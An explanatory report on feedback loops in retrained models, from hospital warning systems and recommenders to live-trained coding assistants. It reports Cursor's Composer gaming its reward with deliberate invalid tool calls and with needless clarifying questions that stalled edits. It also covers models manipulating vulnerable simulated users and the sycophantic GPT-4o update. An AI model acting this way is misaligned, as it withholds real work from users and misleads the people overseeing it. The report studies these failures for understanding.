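Adam and colleagues ran this kind of simulation on 31,269 intensive-care patients from Boston, about 10% of whom had died. The model initially gave false alarms for 20% of survivors. After each update, the researchers reset its threshold to keep that rate at 20% on the altered records, but the rate measured against the patients' original outcomes kept climbing. With a simple linear model, the AUC stayed about the same throughout because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order.

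The usual remedies for drift can make this loop worse. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the earliest data, but with feedback it did worse. Refitting on only the latest year was one of the worst options because it discarded the older, unaffected outcomes, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting quickly to a new records system.

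In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did no significant extra harm if developers added new data to the original data, but did more damage if they used a sliding window that dropped old cases. Larger neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could fit the false outcomes more closely. Running a model silently before launch cannot reveal this problem, because no doctor acts on its mistakes.

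These simulations describe a worst case, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented example, deaths would rise from 100 to 280 per thousand patients, which a hospital would surely notice. In the first paper, the false-alarm rate usually rose more slowly if doctors followed only some of the predictions. In a realistic case, treatment might end too early for a handful of patients a year. That would damage the model less but be much harder to detect.

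### Better discrimination, worse care

A harmful model can look better after deployment even if nobody retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this and illustrates it with palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those with the best chance of surviving six months. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

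With invented figures, the result could look like this:

| | Patients | Survivors when all receive radiotherapy | Survivors when only the slow group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.68 |

After the change, fifteen more people die and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Before the change, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a survivor and a non-survivor. The model ranks 3,600 of them correctly because the survivor has a slow-growing tumour and the non-survivor a fast-growing one. In another 4,800 pairs, both patients have the same kind of tumour, and these ties count as half. The AUC is (3,600 + 2,400)/10,000 = 0.60. After the change, there are 85 × 115 = 9,775 pairs, with 4,500 ranked correctly and 4,275 ties, which gives 0.68. The AUC rises because outcomes for the two kinds of tumour are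 now further apart, which makes it easier to tell survivors from non-survivors.

The theorem covers models that divide patients into two groups. It assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, that it now treats only one of the groups, and that the groups' shares of all patients stay the same. The treatment then changes for only one group, so any change in AUC must come from that group's outcomes. Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on which group it is:

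| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. A successful warning system belongs in the bottom row because treatment brings high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, which lowers the AUC.

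van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated results for a range of treatment effects. They found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC, and that this did not require extreme effects. The situation is not far-fetched either. Doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor forecast. That does not show that the score causes harm, because treatment may really be futile for those patients.

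A real hospital could easily violate these assumptions. Suppose the hospital goes on treating everyone and survival in each group stays the same, but only 20 of the next 200 patients have fast-growing tumours. The AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.54 just because the mix of patients has changed. Someone who applied the table would wrongly conclude that the model had helped. Hospitals also rarely treat everyone or no one, and a new model may change the treatment of several groups at once. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to judge a model after a hospital has introduced it without a proper evaluation.

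### Models that stay calibrated

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed the problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% survived. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital's decisions have not changed average outcomes in either group. A prediction of 40% can be correct both with and without radiotherapy only if radiotherapy makes no difference to that group's survival.

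They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That is true only if the predicted outcome is all that matters, and the hospital in their example also wanted to spare people side effects. If 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours had survived without radiotherapy, the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated and 100 people would have avoided an unpleasant treatment that did not improve their survival.

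Good calibration does not prove that a model is harmless either. A model with many inputs can give the same prediction to different kinds of patients. Suppose a hospital withdraws a treatment, and among patients with a predicted survival of 40%, survival falls from 50% to 30% in one half and rises from 30% to 50% in the other. Average survival stays at 40%, so the calibration check does not detect the harm to the first half. A new drug introduced at the same time could also hide the harm by raising survival again.

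Retraining also removes the warning sign. A version fitted to the new records would predict 25% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 25% would survive. In the earlier theory's terms, this model is performatively stable. An operator who started monitoring at that point would see a well-calibrated model with a higher AUC than the original, but no sign of the 15 additional deaths.

### Evidence from hospitals

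Field evidence on retraining is scarce, and the most direct example relies partly on simulation. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn staff when patients on its medical wards may deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed up 100 consecutive alerts. In surveys, clinicians said they had already expected 36, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next.

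The researchers then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. In the simulation closest to the real hospital, alerts prevented the predicted outcome 10% of the time. Each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. In the earlier version of Vaid and colleagues' study, the AUC fell by 9.5% after one retraining, although the simulated doctors prevented only 5% of the predicted deaths. The size of the effect evidently depends on much more than how often warnings succeed, so a hospital should be wary of using another's estimate.

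Colacci and colleagues report that leaving some patients out of the retraining data may help. They removed those who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. But most of these patients may have had a false alarm. If 100 patients have alerts and 30 deteriorate, removing the other 70 leaves data in which every alert was correct. A model trained on those data might rank patients well but would greatly overestimate their risk. Adam and colleagues instead dropped everyone their model had flagged, whatever the outcome. This worked better than their other methods, although it removes many of the sickest patients from the data.

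The strength of the loop also depends on how many patients the warnings save, which is often unclear. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), a review, found only a handful of trials that randomly assigned wards or hospitals to use a model, and reports that many AI early warning systems have not reduced deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a study in which deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose sepsis alerts were confirmed by staff within three hours. But staff may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or the ward is well staffed, so the faster response may not explain the difference. If a model's alerts rarely change what happens to patients, retraining on their records does little damage, but the hospital also has little reason to keep the model.

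### Tracing the effect of a prediction

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which predictions doctors act on. Developers could then exclude the affected patients from retraining or add an input that marks them. Neither method fully restored performance in their simulations. Models given the extra input relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a model may also learn to associate treatment with higher risk, because doctors usually treat the sickest patients. The model may then raise its predictions for patients whose outcomes treatment has improved.

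It is also hard to record why a doctor acted. A doctor who gives fluids after an alert may have been about to do so anyway. Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting the ward.

Treatment records can help a hospital judge its current model even if they do not solve the retraining problem. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them to the number observed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an alert and 30 of those deteriorate, so 30% of alerts look correct. The hospital treated 10% of all patients before it had the model and now treats 14%, or 40 more people. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, the extra treatment prevented ten cases. Without it, 40 of the 100 patients with alerts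 would have deteriorated, so 40% of the alerts were correct.

In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. But the method depends on a good estimate of how much the treatment lowers risk. If the treatment lowers it by only ten percentage points, it prevented four cases and the corrected figure should be 34%. The method also assumes that the model affects treatment only through its alerts, and it handles only one prediction per patient or hospital visit, whereas many warning systems update their predictions throughout a stay.

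### Trials of the model

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions with a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns doctors, wards or hospitals to work with or without the model. Researchers then compare patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive where doctors did not use the model and 42.5% where they did. A large enough trial would detect that difference regardless of any change in the AUC. Developers can also use data from the group without the model for retraining, because the model's predictions have not affected those patients' outcomes.

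Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. In principle, every retrained version could need a new trial, since it may lead doctors to treat different people. Hospitals could instead keep withholding predictions from a few randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the model, because patients without a prediction may be at greater risk or get less than their fair share of care.

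### Predicting the result of each treatment

Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both favour a different kind of model, which predicts a patient's outcome under a stated treatment (prediction under intervention). For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, it might predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 25% without. A doctor could then see that radiotherapy helps, whereas a single forecast of 40% would show only that the patient is very ill.

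Such models are also less vulnerable to the two loops. When a warning leads doctors to treat more patients, the survival rate of similar patients under each treatment need not change. Developers can therefore retrain on the new records without mistaking the effect of treatment for a lower risk. But as with estimates for refused loan applicants, unrecorded reasons for past decisions can mislead the model. If doctors mainly treat patients who look strong, for example, the model will overestimate the treatment's benefit.

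The model also needs data on both treated and untreated patients. The hospital in the radiotherapy example had always treated everyone, so its records contain nothing about survival without radiotherapy, and it would need evidence from a randomised trial or from hospitals that had not treated everyone. In the ECMO example, the hospital lacks new data on how the patients it refuses would fare with the treatment. If their true chances of survival were 15% with ECMO and zero without it, retraining on patients who were refused ECMO would leave the prediction at 15% instead of lowering it to zero, so doctors could still see that ECMO might help. But if ECMO improved and the true figure rose to 30%, the hospital could not learn this from its own records until it offered the treatment to some of these patients again.

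## Systems that learn from their users' reactions

Video sites, coding tools and chatbots can learn from their users much faster than a hospital can learn from its patients. A video site can record within seconds whether someone kept watching, while a hospital may wait months to find out whether a prediction was right. But a user's reaction is only a rough guide to whether the system helped. A viewer may finish a video and regret the time spent, and a programmer may accept code with a bug in it.

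### From a reaction to a reward

To learn from clicks, a site also needs examples of people not clicking. Its software logs every item it shows, along with the inputs used for the prediction. It labels the item a positive example if the person clicks it and a negative example if they don't click within a time limit. The model then learns to predict clicks in the same way as the loan model learned to predict defaults. To predict watch time instead, the site trains the model on the number of seconds watched.

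A model that writes its own suggestions needs a different method, because nobody can list in advance everything it might write. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the coding-tool company Cursor trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

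0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward makes no suggestion below that level. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training method is called policy gradient. The model chooses partly at random, and the software then adjusts the weights to make each choice more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. This calculation is only valid for choices made by the current version of the model, so after each adjustment Cursor has to release the new version and collect new data on how users respond to it. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

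An operator could instead leave the model unchanged and filter its suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, which found a small separate model that scored each situation on 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the reduction was in suggestions they didn't accept.

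That is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate, but it is little evidence of the accepted code's quality. For example, a correct suggestion might look unfamiliar, so that only 20% of programmers accept it, while 60% accept one that looks right but contains a subtle flaw. Under the simple reward above, the correct suggestion would receive an average reward of −0.05 and the flawed one 0.35, so training would make the flawed one more common.

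Other reactions are also incomplete signals. A click shows that a headline attracted someone, but not whether they liked the article. People may keep watching a video out of interest or inertia, and watch time doesn't show which. A thumbs-up comes only from people who choose to press the button. An operator can combine several reactions into one reward, but someone has to decide how much each should count.

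### Recommenders that train within minutes

Recommender systems were learning from live reactions long before chatbots existed. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, published a paper on Monolith, a system that could learn from a user's reaction within minutes. ByteDance used Monolith in a recommendation product for other businesses, so the paper does not show exactly how TikTok's own feed works, but it does show how this kind of training works.

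When Monolith recommends something, it stores the inputs it used under an identification number. The user's reaction arrives separately, and a program matches it to the stored inputs to make a training example. Monolith keeps recent inputs in memory and older ones on disk, because someone may buy a product days after first seeing it. The training software adjusts the model's parameters as examples arrive and copies the changes every few minutes to the servers that answer users.

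Copying a whole model that often would be impractical. Most of its parameters are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual users and items. Only a small share of users and items produce new data in any few minutes, so Monolith copies only the embeddings that have changed. The rest of the network, which all recommendations share, changes more slowly and needs copying less often.

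People ignore most of what they see, so Monolith also throws away many of the non-clicks in its training data. This makes clicks look more common than they are. If it keeps one in ten non-clicks, the predicted odds of a click are ten times too high. The serving software has to divide those odds by ten, which turns a predicted probability of 50% into about 9%.

In ByteDance's live tests on advertising, frequent updates produced better predictions than training in large batches, as one would expect where interests change by the hour. But fast updates also give early reactions more influence over who sees an item next. If the first few viewers dislike a good video, the site may stop showing it before others can correct the impression, much as the first recorded crimes in the urn model influence where police patrol later.

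### Whether recommendations narrow what people see

Simulations often find that such loops narrow people's choices. In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated recommenders that retrained on behaviour they had already influenced. Users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off. The result depends on how the researchers assume people respond to recommendations, as it does in the simulations by Pagan and colleagues.

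Experiments with real users have often found smaller effects, at least on political opinions. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of a ranked feed. Over three months, those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a purpose-built site with YouTube videos. Slanted recommendations affected what people watched but had little short-term effect on their opinions. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to compare YouTube's recommendations with the videos real people had chosen. For people who watched a lot of partisan content, following the recommendations would have led to less partisan viewing than their own choices did.

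A more recent experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests the opposite. In *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching users from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks made some of their political views more conservative. Switching other users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the switch, so removing the algorithm did not restore their old feed.

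Direct evidence also shows that what users react to differs from what they prefer. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and asked users about the posts. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them.

However, none of these experiments isolates the effect of retraining, because they compared feeds for individual users while the platform's model kept learning from everyone. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts by people who have learned what gets promoted in the ranked feed. To measure the effect of retraining, a platform would have to divide its users into separate communities and train a model for each only on that community's reactions. The small effects in some studies are therefore good evidence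 against rapid changes in most people's opinions, but much weaker evidence about what years of retraining do to a platform.

### Retraining TikTok for the United States

Retraining became a national security issue when the United States forced a change in TikTok's ownership. In January 2026, ByteDance moved the app's US operations into a joint venture owned mainly by American investors. ByteDance kept 19.9% and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which said it would "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data in a cloud environment run by Oracle.

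Retraining had not begun about a week later, a spokesperson told Campaigns & Elections for *Democratic Media Strategists Confront a New Era for TikTok*. By 6 March, the venture's general counsel had written to the White House that it was under way. The Justice Department relied on that letter in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), in which it concluded in July that federal employees could have the app on their work devices. The department reasoned in part that ByteDance had not itself "developed" the current version, because the venture was revising the most critical component.

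In a letter of 29 May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained that the venture had released no timeline or status update. He asked whether it would retrain the core recommendation system or only some components, whether the data would include users' behaviour or just their profiles, and when the new models would go live. The July opinion contains no answers to these questions. As of late 2026, the venture says it has been retraining the algorithm, but the public record does not show whether a fully retrained version has replaced the one it licensed.

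Even a complete retraining would not automatically remove the old algorithm's influence, because US users were reacting to what that algorithm showed them. In Hardt's model of watch time, two videos might each have a quality of 1, with an influence of β = 0.5 and no penalty. If the old model predicted 2 for the first video and 0 for the second, perhaps because someone had suppressed the second video's topic, a model retrained on the resulting data would predict 2 and 1, and the next one would predict 2 and 1.5. The gap halves each time, so the bias fades after several rounds. With β = 0.9, the gap would shrink by only a tenth per round. If the old algorithm never showed the second video, there would be no reactions to it to learn from.

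The venture's other safeguard is a review of the source code. Markey cites a Justice Department official who said that the platform had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. The official also doubted that a review could show that the features served only benign purposes. A review might find a rule that demotes certain videos, which retraining a model would leave in place, but it would not reveal a preference that the model had learned from data and stored in its parameters, which retraining might change.

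### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor has applied its method for Tab to Composer, a much larger model that can read files, run commands and edit code for a programmer. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works well because computers are easy to simulate, but that it is harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. Training on real sessions means developers don't have to guess how users behave.

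Each round begins with the version of Composer that is already live. Cursor uses software in the code editor to record how users respond to it, collecting billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The responses are turned into rewards, which the training system uses to calculate how to change all the model's weights. Cursor then runs automated tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, the new version goes live and starts producing data for the next round. Each round takes about five hours.

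The speed is useful because, as with Tab, the data should come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helped. Rewards from real users are also noisy, so each round needs a lot of data.

Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users at the same time, known as an A/B test. For Composer 1.5, it reported these changes:

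| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first measure is better than an acceptance rate, because a programmer who finds a mistake later will probably remove the edit. But the gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter wait might also explain some of the drop in complaints. None of the three figures directly measures whether the code was correct or secure.

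### How Composer gamed its reward

Training on live reactions also led Composer into reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. One case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, presumably because it seemed to contain nothing worth learning. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

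Discarding these examples made broken calls more likely on difficult tasks. When the model tried a difficult task properly and failed, it got a negative reward, which made a proper attempt less likely next time. A broken call got no reward, positive or negative, so broken calls gained some of the probability that proper attempts lost. This was a form of selective feedback, except that here the model could influence which of its own outcomes the training data left out. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

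In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Suppose, with invented figures, that a risky edit has a 40% chance of earning 1 point and a 60% chance of losing 1. Its average reward is −0.2, while asking a question earns 0, so asking is the better choice even if the instructions are clear. Composer's rate of editing would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened, but Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

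This is hard to spot in any single conversation, because Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and a cautious question looks like good behaviour. Only the overall rate showed that something was wrong.

### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't, so their complaints about each attempted hack serve as a kind of bug report.

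The argument that users will expose reward hacking is sensible for failures they can see. Someone whose coding assistant keeps issuing broken commands will soon be annoyed. But Cursor discovered Composer's unnecessary questions by monitoring how often it edited code, which is not quite the same as users exposing the problem. The problem could not be detected from the reward because the reward itself was faulty. Jackson and colleagues are right that increasing the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture this.

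Users also have to notice a problem in time. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. A security hole may stay hidden for months, and until someone finds it, the edit counts as one the programmer was happy to keep. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work alone for hours before a user checks the result. They think this will produce less but clearer feedback, because the user will judge finished work. Clearer feedback should help with programs that don't run, but not with flaws the user cannot recognize.

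The argument is weakest where people like the behaviour that harms them. In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Average results for all users would barely have shown the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study does not establish how often this happens in products. A few months later, however, a milder version of the problem appeared in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

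### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong.

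The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains the model on a mixture of rewards and believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weight of each reward, but an invented example shows that changing the weights alone may be enough to favor a different answer. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If they make up 50%, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The flattering answer scores higher once user ratings count for more than a third of the total.

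Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The company released the update on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' unease.

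The A/B test could hardly have settled the matter, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. These are the same kind of short-term reactions that had helped to cause the problem, so a more flattering model might do well on them. An A/B test shows which version people react to more favourably, but that is not enough to judge a chatbot that advises people on personal decisions.

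By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published before the fuller account of 2 May, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The 2 May account also promised tests for sycophancy and said that the company would be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

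The episode partly supports Cursor's argument, because wide use revealed within days what the tests had missed. But people had to interpret what was happening. An automatic loop that treated every thumbs-up as success could have made the model even more flattering in response to the same week's reactions.

### Training on what earlier models wrote

Users also influence future models when they publish a model's output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of software that labels photographs. Some people accept its labels and post the labeled photos online, where the developers later collect them as training data. Google had already encountered a similar problem with machine translation, and began marking its own translations so that it could recognize them.

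Suppose the training data contain photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the photos shows which is which. A model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse. If the model labels half of all new photos and people correctly label the other half, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% towards 83%. If the model instead labelled a random two thirds of them nurses, the share would stay at 67%, but only about 56% of the model's labels would be correct, instead of 67%.

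Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a general limit. Let m be the number of new human-labelled examples in each round and k the number labelled by the model. If training adds a bias of at most δ to whatever is in the data, the total bias added over any number of rounds is at most:

δ × (m + k) / m

If δ is two percentage points and the model supplies 80% of new labels, the limit is ten points. This limit holds however long the loop runs, because human labels keep pulling the data back. It assumes that the model does not affect which photos people take.

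In their experiments, feedback amplified gender bias in image labels and made generated text more toxic and repetitive. Text generators that picked words at random according to their probabilities were much more stable than ones that searched for the most likely text. The researchers also stabilized a generator of the second kind by deliberately fitting it too closely to its training data, so that its output reproduced the data's variety.

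In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models wrote increasingly repetitive or nonsensical text, a failure known as model collapse. Chance alone can start the process. If a phrase occurs in one of every hundred sentences and the next model trains on a hundred sentences from the current one, there is a 37% chance that the phrase will be missing from them, in which case no later model in the series can learn it.

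But developers can keep the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that errors stay limited if each new batch is added to the old data instead of replacing it. Suppose each model estimates an average and then generates the next batch around its estimate. The tenth model has ten times the expected squared error of the first if every model trains on the latest batch alone, but 1.55 times if every model trains on all the batches so far. With all the batches kept, no later model exceeds 1.65 times.

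Keeping all the earlier data, including generated text, slows the correction of errors in the first batch, an effect Hardt also analyses. In a simple case where a tenth of each new batch is human text and each model reproduces its training data exactly, training on the latest batch alone halves an initial error in seven rounds. Halving it takes more than a thousand rounds if the developers keep every batch, including the faulty first one.

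Model-written data can also be useful if something other than the model checks them. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. A task might be to delete a feature from an application, with a test of whether the application still worked. The test supplies information that the model could not have made up. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, but the simulations show what can happen when each model learns only from its predecessor's unchecked output.

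### Which assistants learn from live use

Composer and Tab are the clearest public examples of language models whose weights have changed several times a day in response to users. Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor's approach was unusual and that most other providers release a new model only every few months. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that the weights of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini change continuously from live use, although companies disclose too little to rule out smaller experiments.

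Cursor's current practice is less clear. Composer 2.5 learned mainly in a simulated version of Cursor's software, and a live loop could then supplement that training. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026 (The Next Web, *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*) and has since renamed the product Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). The new owner may have kept, changed or dropped the five-hour cycle.

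Before the sale, Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations or kinds of work, each of which would learn from its own users. Two programmers could then open the same product on the same day and get models with different weights, and test results for one model would not necessarily apply to the other.

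## Testing and monitoring an update

An operator needs evidence that a new version of its model is safe to release, whether it updates the model every five hours, as Cursor did, or once a year. Careful operators collect that evidence in stages and expose more people to the new version at each stage. A hospital might do this after retraining the model it uses to warn staff when patients may deteriorate.

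### From candidate to full release

The hospital starts with a regression test, which runs the old and new versions on the same stored cases to check whether anything has got worse. The test takes little effort and catches software errors and lost abilities before anyone is at risk. *RADE* (2026), which describes a framework for operating language-model systems, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set from changed conditions. It also proposes measuring change by the share of cases where the two versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person.

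In the earlier loan example, this share would be 4% if the update corrected 40 mistakes per thousand applicants and introduced none, but 10% if it corrected 70 and introduced 30. The measure does not detect when a chatbot still answers a question but the answer has become wrong, so operators also need to score the content of the answers.

Stored cases cannot reveal a problem with data that the hospital began receiving last month, so the hospital runs the new version silently on current patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted whether infants had an obstructed kidney. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50, no better than chance, when researchers ran it silently. The patients' ages and the side on which obstructed kidneys occurred had shifted, and the images came in a different format. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and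 0.91 on two further sets of patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* nevertheless reports that this stage has received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical evaluation.

A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to the new version's alerts. It can also make the new version look more accurate than it is. Suppose only the old version flags a certain 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff act on the alerts and prevent deterioration in 15 of the 30. The records then show only 15 cases that the new version missed, although it failed to flag all 30.

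Next, the hospital switches one ward to the new version. It may discover that the alerts arrive too late or that nurses find them confusing. But one ward is too small to rule out a rare harm. If the new version causes a serious error for one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that no such error will occur in a ward with 500 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the rule of three, which drug-safety researchers use in this situation. If none of n patients suffers the harm, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n. For 500 patients, that limit is six in 1,000.

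The problem is harder if the harm also occurs under the old version, because the hospital then has to compare rates. It can do this by randomly assigning patients or wards to one version or the other. The table shows how many patients it needs, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate:

| Rate of the harm | Patients without a case needed to rule out a higher rate | Patients per group needed to detect a doubling |
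|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |

A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need more than two years for the comparison in the middle row, and longer if it randomised whole wards. Randomised comparisons therefore work best for measuring effects on common outcomes. They also miss any outcome that nobody chose to measure, as happened in OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o. They are rare in medicine. Researchers who analysed 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness (HealthDay, 2026).

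If something goes wrong, the hospital can roll back to the old version, provided it has saved that version in full, including its thresholds. Rolling back prevents further errors from the new version, but the records that version influenced remain and may go into the next round of training. The old version may also be out of date, since that is often why the hospital replaced it. In a chatbot with memory, notes written under the new version can remain after a rollback, so *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends saving versions of stored memories that can be restored separately from the model.

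### Updates that break what used to work

Doctors who use a model for months learn when they can rely on it. If an update makes mistakes on the kinds of patients the old version judged correctly, doctors may keep trusting the model for those patients, and care may get worse even though the model is more accurate on average. A backward-compatible update stays right where the old version was right. In the loan example, the old model was right about 860 of 1,000 applicants. An update that corrects 70 mistakes and introduces 30 new ones is right about 830 of those 860, or 96.5%.

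That percentage depends on the threshold for each version, but many hospitals use a model only to rank patients by risk. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposed a measure for such models. Like the AUC, it uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. Among the pairs that the old version ranked correctly, it measures the share that the new version also ranks correctly.

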